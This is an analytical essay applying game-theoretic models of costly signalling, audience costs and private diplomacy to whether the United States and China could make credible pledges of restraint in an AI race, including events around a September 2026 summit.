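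Go back to a gain of 1 from arming alone and a loss of 5 from falling behind, and let costs run evenly from 0 to 8, so that some states would never arm. Without the extremist, each state arms if its cost is below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. With the extremist, the equations in *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), Baliga and Sjöström's plainer account of the same model, give three results:

- If A's cost is between 2.15 and 3.5, the extremist makes a provocative statement. B's chance of arming jumps to 62.5%, and A, which expects this, arms for certain.
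- If A's cost is lower, A will arm anyway. The extremist stays silent so as not to alarm B.
- If A's cost is higher, A would refrain even after a provocation, so the extremist again stays silent.

B can also learn something unwelcome from silence, because silence rules out the states in the middle and leaves a larger share of very tough ones. After silence, A arms with a probability of 32% and B with a probability of 29%, compared with 25% for each if the extremist did not exist.

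Both governments would be better off if they ignored the extremist, but neither can safely do so alone. A arms because B has heard the same provocation, not because A has learned anything from it, so a private message to A would achieve nothing. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which they say helped to spark the Second Intifada.

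In this game, where each side arms out of fear of the other, an extremist who is known to want an arms race can do harm that a known pacifist cannot undo. A known pacifist can influence events only in games where toughness on one side makes the other back down. An AI company could act as the extremist if it profited from a race, had influence with its own government and publicly demanded victory over the other country.

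### Which game describes the AI race

Baliga and Sjöström's result applies to AI only if few governments would race if they were sure their rival would not. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this condition holds for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from the premises of those who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its maker if it escaped control. They argue that a race would make loss of control more likely and might provoke the other side to attack before the system was finished. Even the winner might lose its democracy to the few people in charge of the system.

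They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and refraining alone 0. A state should then race only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race exceeds eight in nine. The example shows how much less reassurance matters when racing has little to offer.

A shared danger can make a state less willing to race. Suppose, in the earlier example, that each state that races imposes an expected loss of 1.5 on both states because its system might escape control. With μ = 1, c = 2 and d = 5, A now races only if it thinks the chance that B will race is above 62.5%, up from 25%. The danger can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If μ is 3 instead, A would gain 1 by racing alone without the danger, but lose 0.5 with it.

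Those who think a moratorium is unworkable argue that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the incentive in a prisoner's dilemma, though they do not always use the term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes the passage. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made a similar case in response to an October 2025 public call to prohibit superintelligence. It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment.

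Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the disagreement as one about the size of the danger. In their model two states either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause. C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states that see the contest as winner-takes-all, their formulas give these results:

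| Harm from loss of control (C) | Stable outcome | What a pledge to pause could do |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race | Nothing, since each would race even against a rival that paused |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Help them to settle on pausing |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause | Nothing, since each would pause anyway |

If one state is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the laggard races to catch up, which makes the laggard's pledge worthless. The boundaries are sensitive to the assumptions, and fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the states are twice as unsure about the technology.

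Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show that any government is above 1.6. Their paper has not passed peer review, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, have also studied the question. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, covers both kinds of game in one model, despite its title.

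A bare pledge should change nothing if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where only penalties or inspection could help, but it might matter a great deal if the race is a stag hunt. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. A Chinese promise that lowered the second estimate below 10% would reverse the decision. But Katzke and Futerman call a public statement a relatively weak commitment device and favor verification.

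The shared danger that makes a sincere state more willing to keep its promise also makes a false promise more valuable. In the modified example with μ = 1, an A that means to race gains 2.5 from B's restraint, up from 1, because B's system can no longer escape and harm it. A racing government would also like its rival to believe that AI is very dangerous. B therefore cannot take A's warnings at face value, which may be partly why Beijing was so suspicious of Amodei's essay.

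How governments talk about racing is a poor guide to whether they are committed to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. But if China were determined to race, it would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Trump's rejection of controls on superintelligence, in his Shenzhen remarks, would count as "Hawk" in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where a state that says "Hawk" is willing to hold back if its rival also says "Hawk". Nothing suggests that either government interprets his remarks that way.

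## Models of tying hands and sinking costs

In a prisoner's dilemma, B has no reason to believe A's promise unless A puts something at stake. The standard models of how states do this come from Fearon's work on threats.

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon questioned the common assumption that a government shows its resolve by mobilising troops. According to Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2004), Fearon argued that mobilisation can convey information only if it carries "some cost or disincentive that affects low-resolve more than high-resolve states". Leaders in a crisis seemed unlikely to worry much about the money spent on troops, so he looked to domestic politics. A leader who escalates a dispute in public and then gives way loses support at home. Each escalation brings both leaders closer to the point where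 neither is willing to back down, and a leader who keeps escalating reveals resolve. Some scholars concluded that open political competition lets democracies signal their intentions more credibly, and used this to explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

### Fearon's two signals

Three years later Fearon compared audience costs with sunk costs. Economists already had a similar distinction, which *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces to Michael Spence. Spence separated signals that are costly whatever the buyer does from contracts whose terms depend on what the buyer later discovers.

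In Fearon's game, a defender holds something that a challenger wants, and neither knows how much the other values it. The defender chooses the size of a signal, m, which can be zero. The challenger sees the signal and decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender fights or gives way. In the diagrams in the supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a defender that sinks costs loses m in every outcome, while one that ties its hands loses m only if it gives way to a challenge.

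Suppose the defender's value for the prize, v, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The defender would win a war half the time, and a war would lower its payoff by 2 whether it won or lost. Fighting is then worth v/2 − 2 and giving way is worth 0, so without a signal the defender fights only if v is above 4. Every challenger will challenge a defender it expects to give way, but only one in five wants the prize enough to challenge a defender that is sure to fight.

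A defender can prove its resolve by spending 3.2 in advance. One that values the prize at v = 3 would give way when challenged, so spending would let it keep the prize 80% of the time. That benefit is worth 2.4, less than the 3.2 it spent. Only defenders that value the prize at more than 4 gain by spending, and they would fight anyway.

The defender can now stake 2, which it loses only if it gives way. A defender with a value of 3 would lose 0.5 by fighting and 2 by giving way, so it would fight if challenged. It gains 2.3 on average, because most challengers leave it alone. By the same arithmetic, every defender with a value above 0.44 makes the stake and would fight if challenged.

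| Signal | Defenders that send it | Defender's average gain | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 3.2 in advance | 60% | 1.6 | 12% |
| Stake 2 on not giving way | 96% | 4.1 | 19% |

Fearon proved the same pattern for his full model. No leader bluffs with either signal, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. In the example, the extra wars come from defenders with values between 0.44 and 4. They tie their hands because they give up little by doing so, and then fight for something they would otherwise have surrendered.

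Fearon noted that the reasoning against bluffing does not seem to apply in every real case. Yoder (2026) explains part of that reasoning in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*: a resolved state loses nothing by raising its stake, so a small stake looks like an admission of weakness. B might apply this to A's promise that humans will decide every "major" military action, and ask why A did not promise more if it was sincere. But A might also have honest reasons for limiting the promise, such as wanting machines to shoot down incoming missiles.

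### Military moves and Quek's four types

Slantchev objected that mobilisation sinks costs and ties hands at once, so it does not fit either of Fearon's types. Troops cost money whatever happens next, but they also improve the chance of victory, which makes fighting more attractive than giving way. In his model, a challenger that places little value on a territory does not mobilise. One that values it moderately raises enough troops to fight and then attacks, while one that values it highly raises so many that the defender gives up. Two states can also arm until both prefer war, even though neither is still unsure about the other. Since a government can commit itself this way without involving voters, Slantchev doubted that democracies have a special advantage in signalling.

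Acts of restraint can also sink costs and tie hands at the same time. A state that scraps a weapon loses what it paid for it and makes a later attack harder, while a declaration alone does neither.

Quek noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in two respects: when the state pays, and whether the payment depends on what it does afterwards. Combining these gives four types:

| | The state pays whatever it does | The cost depends on what it does |
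|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs, such as burning money | Reducible costs, such as building bomb shelters that would make a later war less costly |
| Paid later | Instalment costs, such as maintaining a nuclear base abroad | Tied-hands costs, such as losing voters after backing down |

Many real signals combine several types. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Quek classes the evacuation as a reducible cost, because it would have lowered American losses in a war. The blockade itself involved instalment costs, since the navy would have had to maintain it for months. A state can often stop incurring instalment costs, however, so it may have to tie its hands to make a promise to continue credible. Quek's experiments tested all four types only on threats, not on promises of restraint.

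### When a penalty holds a state to its pledge

In Fearon's game, both sides see whether the defender gives way, but a breach of a restraint pledge may stay secret. Let g be what A would gain by breaking the pledge, d the chance that others detect the breach, and K what exposure would cost A. The pledge binds A only if:

d × K > g

If the chance of detection, d, is 0.5 and the penalty, K, is 14, the expected penalty is 7. This would deter a state that would gain 1 or 6 by cheating, but not one that would gain 20. If A could reduce d to 0.1, the expected penalty would fall to 1.4, and only the state that would gain 1 would keep its word.

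What B learns from the pledge depends on what it costs each of these states to make it. Without a pledge, each would simply take its gain. A state that pledges and complies gives up its gain, while one that pledges and cheats expects to lose 7. Each picks the cheaper course, so the pledge costs the three states 1, 6 and 7. They will make it only if B's trust is worth more to them than that:

| Value of B's trust to A | States that pledge | States that pledge and then cheat |
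|---|---|---|
| 5 | The one that would gain 1 | None |
| 6.5 | Those that would gain 1 or 6 | None |
| 10 | All three | The one that would gain 20 |

The penalty for a false pledge is at most 7, however much the cheat could gain. Once A values B's trust at more than 7, B can no longer tell the states apart by whether they pledge, though it can still count on two of the three to comply.

Mistaken accusations weaken the penalty further. Suppose others wrongly blame a compliant A 20% of the time. Cheating then raises A's chance of punishment by only 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 4.2, so the state that would gain 6 from cheating no longer has a reason to comply. A sincere state also expects to lose 2.8 by making the pledge. Vague pledges are especially prone to mistaken accusations because observers can disagree about what counts as a breach.

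### Why an aggressive state gains most from feigning restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply these models to a case where the gain from cheating might be enormous. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival. To trample other great powers, it would need a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every sphere of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could give any state such an advantage, but a rival that feared this outcome might start a preventive war while it still could.

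In their game, A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If B does not start a war, A acquires the advantage and chooses whether to use it. Only an aggressive A would gain from using it, and B would then lose more than a war would have cost. Suppose a war costs each side 5, an aggressive A would gain 20 from using the advantage, and B would lose 30 if A used it.

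If A tries to prove its restraint by destroying something valuable, a restrained A will sacrifice up to 5 to avoid a war. An aggressive A will sacrifice up to 25, because it avoids the same war and then gains 20, so it can match any sacrifice a restrained A would make. In Fearon's game, willingness to sacrifice is evidence of honesty because the honest defender values the prize most. Here the liar gains most from being believed. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

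A state that ties its hands can do better, but mainly by constraining its conduct. A penalty of 20 or more would make even an aggressive A leave its advantage unused, so B could hold back without knowing which type it faced. The pledge would reveal A's type only if the penalty were at least 25 and an aggressive A thought that leaving its advantage unused was at least as bad as an early war, perhaps because B might catch up.

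Patell and Guest assume that the penalty always follows a breach. This is reasonable for trampling, which nobody could hide, but not for a secret decision to let machines choose targets. If others had only an even chance of detecting the breach, A's penalty for exposure would have to be 40 instead of 20.

Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could be so large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach benefited the United States. Other countries normally punish a state by withholding future cooperation, but a state that dominated them might no longer need it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. B needs to know how A will behave when A is far stronger than it is now, and a penalty that seems heavy today may then seem trivial. They think some audience costs would remain, since the United States might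 prefer prospering among willing partners to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make its promise credible.

Their type shift problem is that A's leaders, or their aims, may change before A acquires the advantage. If p is the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive, B expects to lose 30 × p by holding back, so it will hold back only if p is at most about 17%. If each change of leadership carried a 5% risk, four changes would raise p above this limit.

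This calculation assumes that A would use its advantage if it turned aggressive. It would do so only if the penalty was too small to deter an aggressive state. Type shift therefore most weakens pledges that only reveal what A's present leaders want. A large enough penalty would still bind their successors, unless the successors valued domination more than anyone had expected.

### Deposits that a state forfeits

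Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, because these do not depend on whether voters want to punish their leaders. In Quek's example, a state that builds bomb shelters recovers part of the cost if it fights. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that a state recovers its costs by showing restraint. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. In their model, the deposit must be worth at least what an aggressive A would gain by trampling B, which is 20 in the example.

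A state that would get its deposit back on a fixed date could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that the owner can use without possessing it. The United States could house many AI chips in a country over which it had little control, and run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

It might also be hard to make the deposit large enough, because a country enriched by AI might barely miss assets that seem valuable today. An aggressive United States could try to take the deposit back by force, but if the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on B, the United States would have to strike the host and B at once.

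Escrow also requires a host willing to punish a state that has just overpowered a rival. Patell and Guest consider a mechanism that would remove the host's discretion by automatically disabling important American assets when it detected an American first strike. A false alarm could be disastrous without an override, but an override might let the United States escape the penalty. They say the United States seems very unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

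Patell and Guest are more hopeful if B is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it. Suppose B puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 70%. It then has a 21% chance of losing 30, by its own estimate. That is an expected loss of 6.3, so B prefers a war in which it would lose 5. If the United States can lower only the last estimate to 50%, B's expected loss falls to 4.5 and it does not go to war. Patell and Guest think sustained diplomacy might shift such an estimate a little, because even noisy evidence about intentions has some value. But their formal model does not explain how, because in the model an aggressive state would copy whatever a restrained one did.

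### Giving up what only an aggressor values

A sacrifice can still separate benign states from aggressors if aggressors lose more by making it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used this idea in his model of reassurance. In Yoder's outline of such models, state B does not know whether state A prefers mutual cooperation, as in a stag hunt, or would rather exploit B, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A benign A loses little by passing up an easy chance to expand, because it places little value on exploiting B, while an aggressive A gives up something it wants.

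Suppose A could seize an island worth 1 to a benign state and 12 to an aggressor, and B would respond with opposition that lowers A's payoff by 5. Only an aggressor would take the island, so B can infer A's type from whether A takes it. The sacrifices in Patell and Guest's model cannot reveal this much because they lower both types' payoffs equally.

Patell and Guest's argument applies again if A also expects a decisive advantage later. An aggressor that leaves the island alone now avoids B's opposition, which is worth 5, and keeps its chance of gaining 20 later. If it puts that chance at 10%, waiting is worth 7 and it still takes the island. At 50%, waiting is worth 15 and it leaves the island alone, as a benign state would. In this example, leaving the island alone no longer distinguishes an aggressor from a benign state once the chance passes 35%. B should therefore learn more from sacrifices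 that A makes before a decisive advantage looks likely, although the type shift problem makes early evidence less reliable as time passes.

Yoder reports that in models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently pursue what they want at once, even if this provokes opposition or reduces their future power. If B sees A hold back, it can therefore rule out that A is one of the most impatient aggressors, but not that A is a patient one, which may be more dangerous if A's power is growing.

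### Why reassurance is harder than coercion

Yoder compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to show that it will fight unless it gets concessions. He argues that reassurance is harder, though not impossible, partly because changes in power affect the two differently. A rising state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing when it is stronger, so its growing power makes its threats more credible. But a rising state that cooperates now may only be waiting until it is stronger. For example, China cooperated with US-led institutions in the early 2000s, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same to avoid containment. The United States hedged against China's rise.

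Even an honest state may make itself less safe by trying to reassure others. A resolved state can stake its reputation on a threat without giving anything up, but most signals proposed for reassurance, such as cutting forces or forgoing easy expansion, leave the sender more exposed to third parties. Kydd suggests that leaders could tie their hands by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, but Yoder replies that this would also restrain them against other enemies. If honest states will send only weak signals, aggressive states can easily copy those signals.

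A state could try to limit the penalty to breaking one promise to one rival, but then it needs an audience that cares about that promise. Yoder thinks hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for abandoning a concession to an adversary, and survey experiments on assurances provide some support for this view. Allies might punish the leader, but only if they dislike the change of policy, matter to the state that made the promise, and can credibly threaten to leave.

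B may also misread why A is holding back. If A keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons because its software is unreliable, B learns little about whether A would exploit an advantage in cyberwarfare. In Yoder's account, a state with hostile aims will try to make its cooperative acts look like evidence of general goodwill. In coercive bargaining, by contrast, a state usually wants to reveal which issue matters most to it, as Kennedy did over Berlin.

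Fearon had already doubted that leaders can tie their hands for long, because leaders and circumstances change. In a passage that Yoder quotes, he wrote that sunk costs may therefore be "the only feasible options" for signalling over the long term. But Patell and Guest's model suggests that sunk costs fail when an aggressor has much more to gain from trust than a benign state does. A long-term pledge about AI faces both problems.

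Kydd's mechanism helps only if A can give up something that an aggressor values far more than a benign state does. General-purpose AI is a poor candidate, because a benign government also wants it for medicine, industry and defence against third parties. A tool built to disable B's nuclear command system would be a better candidate. B would still have to see that A had given it up, and Patell and Guest stress how hard it is to verify that a state has no hidden AI systems.

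### How CSET classified AI measures

CSET used the same four types of cost in its 2023 report on AI signals. The table lists CSET's examples and what each would have to achieve to make a restraint pledge credible.

| Type of cost | Measures listed by CSET | What would make them evidence of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Unilateral policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test AI models | Someone notices a breach and punishes it heavily enough |
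| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration rules, large investments in testing facilities | An aggressive state would be less willing to pay for them |
| Instalment costs | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for AI chips in data centres | The state cannot easily stop, and an aggressive state would be less willing to continue |
| Reducible costs | Investment in more interpretable models, work on standards, alternative system designs | The state recovers its costs only if it keeps the pledge |

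Several of these measures would benefit a state whether or not it meant to keep a pledge. Even an aggressive government needs testing facilities to make sure its weapons work in combat. It would also benefit from interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, even after breaking a pledge. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting AI models to follow written specifications. Governments and developers already want this, so paying for it signals little unless they spend more than they otherwise would.

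Chip accounting may be more useful for detecting cheating than as a sunk cost. If A would lose 14 by being exposed, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% raises the expected penalty from 1.4 to 7. Any state could afford the accounting, but one that planned to cheat would have much more to fear from it.

CSET's treatment of public statements is harder to defend. CSET classes them as tying hands, which assumes that a government "will pay a price" for backing down (*Summary of Decoding Intentions*). Publishing a promise may help others to punish a government for breaking it, but publication alone does not give them the means or the motive to do so. To show that a statement ties A's hands, CSET would need evidence about how likely cheating is to be detected, what A would lose if exposed and what A would gain by cheating.

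The statements on CSET's list also differ in how easily others could detect a breach. Outsiders could rarely check a promise to keep humans in control of weapons. If a government instead promised that developers would publish test results before releasing each new model, anyone could check whether the results had appeared. The chance of detecting a breach would be close to 1, so the same penalty for exposure would deter cheating even if the gain from it were much larger.

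## Models of private assurances and multiple audiences

In most of the models so far, A speaks only to influence B. But when a president talks about AI, voters, allies and technology companies are listening too, and each may act on what it hears. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons modelled this problem in 1989 as a game in which an informed speaker can address two listeners together in public or separately in private. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) later extended their game.

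The speaker knows which of two situations is real, and each of the two listeners wants to choose the action that suits that situation. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from the two responses, and the message itself does not affect it. In private, the speaker will be honest with a listener only if the truth brings it a better response from that listener than a lie would. In public, the truth only has to bring a higher total payoff from the two responses.

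### A second listener can make a pledge honest

Suppose A plans either to hold back on military AI or to race. B will relax if it thinks A will hold back. The second listener is a group of hawkish legislators in A, who will fund its AI programme only if they think it means to race. The table shows what A gains or loses when a listener believes it will hold back instead of believing it will race.

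| A's real plan | Effect of B's response | Effect of the hawks' response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Race | +3 | −5 | −2 |

In private, A would promise B restraint whatever its plan and would always tell the hawks that it will race, so neither listener would learn anything. In public, a restrained A still promises restraint, because it has little use for the funding it would lose. A racing A admits its plan, because it values its funding more than B's trust. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, meaning that A can speak credibly to both listeners at once but not to either in private.

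These hawks punish A for making a commitment, whereas the voters in Fearon's work punish a leader for breaking one. The hawks' anger therefore helps B learn A's plan but doesn't bind A to it, because they would welcome a later decision to race.

B also has to understand A's politics. If B thought the hawks could lower a racing A's payoff by only 2, it would expect every A to promise restraint and would ignore the promise.

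### A second listener can also ruin honesty

Suppose A has decided whether humans or machines will order nuclear retaliation. A wants B to know in either case. If machines will order it, the certainty of retaliation deters an attack. If humans will, B might put its own forces on hair-trigger alert unless it knows this. The hawks despise any promise of human control. This table shows the effect on A of convincing each listener that humans will decide.

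| Who will really decide | Effect of B's response | Effect of the hawks' response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +3 | −5 | −2 |
| Machines | −2 | −5 | −7 |

A would tell B the truth in private. In public, A would always say that machines will decide, so B would learn nothing. The hawks' presence would therefore subvert honest communication between A and B. If the hawks could reduce A's payoff by only 1, A would be honest in public too, and the hawks would learn the truth, which they would not hear if A spoke to B in private.

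When a speaker has only two possible types, if it would be honest with each listener separately, it will also be honest with both together, because its gains from honesty with each add up. McLean found that this can fail when the speaker has three possible types, and called this mutual subversion. For example, A might be willing to tell B whether its machines can launch missiles, and to tell an ally whether they would defend the ally's territory, but unwilling to let either hear what it tells the other.

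### Four listeners in September 2026

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Late on the last night, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next day, Xinhua listed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing respected the American choice of term (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026), but this was not the same as agreeing to use it. Trump also wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name, which China had not explicitly confirmed (NDTV Profit, *China-US AI Talks*).

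The two accounts otherwise matched. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government promised any restraint, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China because America was ahead (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

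Beijing could learn only a little from the remark about brakes. With midterm elections due on 3 November, a president with private doubts about racing might have said the same thing. Suppose 90% of governments determined to race would make the remark, as would 60% of those open to slowing down. If Beijing started from even odds, it should then put the chance that Washington was determined to race at 60%.

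But Trump's home audience was divided. MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* cited a poll in which 44% of his supporters said they would prefer a pause. If he could have pleased many of them by promising caution, his refusal is stronger evidence of his intentions. If only 30% of governments open to slowing down would have talked as he did, Beijing's estimate should rise to 75%. On the other hand, he had reason to reassure investors whatever he planned, because technology investment accounted for over a third of American growth in the second quarter, according to an estimate reported in Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’*.

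The new dialogue is some evidence that Washington wanted a way to exchange warnings, since Trump accepted it while telling voters that he did not want to work with China. But he may have accepted it partly because leaders like to have something to announce after a state visit, and the list of eight outcomes also included two pandas for Atlanta's zoo. Beijing had already announced in May that the two governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

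Domestic hawks could infer that Trump would not openly agree to a slowdown. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had already argued that a pause would "hand the frontier to China". But the hawks could not rule out a private concession, because a president who had made one would have a strong reason to deny it.

Allies heard two incompatible descriptions of the US-China AI dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and advocated a central role for the United Nations (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). An ally that wanted common rules had good reason to believe Kratsios, since his statement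 could only disappoint it. Guo told such countries what they wanted to hear, so his statement was weaker evidence of what Beijing would accept.

American developers got the clearest message. Trump said on 29 September that he would "never stifle" the technology and praised "tremendous self-regulation", according to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*. Developers would notice new restrictions at once and could withdraw their political support, so this promise comes closer to tying his hands than anything he told Beijing. It also gave Beijing a reason to doubt any later American pledge of restraint, because that pledge would depend on companies he had just promised freedom.

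The private talks left outsiders with less evidence of what was agreed. Babel, a Ukrainian news outlet citing Reuters, reported that Trump insisted Xi had accepted his plan to leave things as they were, while Xi had apparently favoured more regulation. Without a shared record, either leader can give his own audience the version that suits it.

### Why secrecy might help, and why it might not

The political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki argued in 2007 that secret diplomacy can be efficient. As Gyarmathy and Lukyanov summarise his reasoning in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2026), a public threat can make it harder for the target to concede peacefully, because its own audience may then punish it for conceding.

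Suppose A threatens to start an arms race unless B abandons an autonomous missile. B would lose 5 from the arms race and 2 from giving up the missile, so it gives up the missile if A makes the threat privately. If A makes the threat publicly, B's leader would also lose 4 at home for yielding to a foreigner. Conceding would then bring a total loss of 6, so B keeps the missile and accepts the arms race.

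The same reasoning applies when A offers restraint in exchange for restraint. Secrecy helps here because B can accept a private offer without seeming to submit, even if B's opinion of A is unchanged. B should therefore not treat A's preference for a back channel as a sign of bad faith, since a sincere A that wanted B to respond would have good reason to choose one.

Sceptics reply that a private assurance carries no information because the state giving it risks nothing. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov prove a version of this claim in a model where a state is either "normal" (it prefers peace if it expects peace) or "bad" (it always attacks). Both types want the other side not to attack, so both send any costless message that would make an attack less likely, and the message doesn't reveal which type sent it.

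The proof depends on the assumptions in this version that only one state speaks and that no type cares more about learning its rival's plans than about lulling it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, where both states speak and the fairly tough types care more about learning the rival's plans than about lulling it, costless talk does carry information. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also cite Katagiri and Min's study of documents from the Berlin Crisis, which found that elites often gave private statements more credence than public ones.

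### Putting something at risk in private

A private message carries a risk if its exposure would hurt the sender. In the first table, B's trust is worth 3 to A, and the hawks would reduce a restrained A's payoff by 1 and a racing A's by 5. If a private promise has a 20% chance of leaking, the average loss is only 0.2 for a restrained A and 1 for a racing A. Both losses are smaller than the value of B's trust, so both types still make the promise and B learns nothing from it. A racing A would be deterred only if the chance of a leak were above 60%, at which point the channel would hardly be private.

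Hawks might be angrier about a secret promise to a rival than about a public one. If discovery would hurt A four times as much as a public promise, a 20% chance of a leak means an expected loss of 0.8 for a restrained A and 4 for a racing A. Only the restrained A then makes the promise, so B can believe it. A leader who takes a real political risk at home to reassure a rival may therefore convey more in private than in a speech, if the rival can see the risk.

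Trump's remark about brakes might lead Beijing to take a secret promise to slow down more seriously. Because he has publicly ruled out a slowdown, he has more to lose if the promise becomes known than a president who had said nothing. But this would make his promise more credible only if Beijing thought exposure would hurt him more if he was really racing than if he was holding back. If exposure would hurt him equally either way, Beijing could not infer from his willingness to risk it whether he was racing.

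B may be able to tie A's hands by threatening to publish the promise if it catches A cheating. The threat is stronger if the leak would reach people who value restraint, such as allies that had based their own policies on A's restraint. Hawks may forgive A for having made the promise once they learn that A deceived a rival.

### When public reconciliation helps or harms

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's main model, first released in November 2025, concerns costly reassurances. Leaders of two states meet repeatedly, each time with an experienced leader facing a newcomer from the other state. Two normal states are in a stag hunt, so each chooses peace only if it is confident enough that the other will.

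In a model by Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, each leader remembers only whether the other side seemed to attack at their first meeting. This memory is sometimes wrong, which can start a conflict between two normal states. Before the second meeting, the leader can send a costly private reassurance. They conclude that such reassurances prevent some conflicts from starting but do not shorten those already under way.

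Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then let some messages leak, along with their outcomes. If a leaked reassurance leads to peace, everyone learns that both states are normal, because a bad state never makes peace. All later leaders can then choose peace, which the paper calls a peace trap. If conflict follows, later leaders expect more conflict and attack first. Two normal states can fall into this conflict trap because one of them doubted a sincere message. Even a small chance of a leak makes both outcomes possible. If a tenth of reassurances leak, the first leak comes after ten messages on average, and its result can keep the two states at peace or in conflict permanently.

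Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend public pledges when institutions or audiences would treat one success as a reason to keep cooperating, and back channels otherwise. In a variant where the public may forget what happened, the traps are long-lasting rather than permanent. With a 5% chance of forgetting in each period, a failure damages relations for 20 periods on average.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's paper has not passed peer review, and parts of its argument are faulty. They claim that only leaders with alarming memories will make a sacrifice to reassure a rival. But by their own formulas, a leader with a peaceful memory is more confident of facing a normal state and so gains more from sending the message. When the sacrifice is small, the listener in their model also sometimes trusts a sender who is certain to attack, which no rational listener would do. Their claims about how long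 conflicts last rely on that case. The two traps depend only on the simpler point that a visible success proves goodwill, while a visible failure can make each side expect the worst. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov suggest testing this on documented leaks but have not done so.

When states make pledges about military AI, failures may be easier to see than successes. Outsiders may never confirm that A's officers have kept control of every launch, but if one machine fires without permission, the whole world may find out. Publicity would then create the risk of a conflict trap with little chance of the matching peace trap.

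### Which channel tells a rival more

The better channel depends mainly on who else would react to the pledge and which kind of government that reaction would hurt most.

| Circumstances | Channel that tells B more | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks would cost a racing government more than B's trust is worth to it, but a restrained government less | Public | Only a restrained government would make the pledge |
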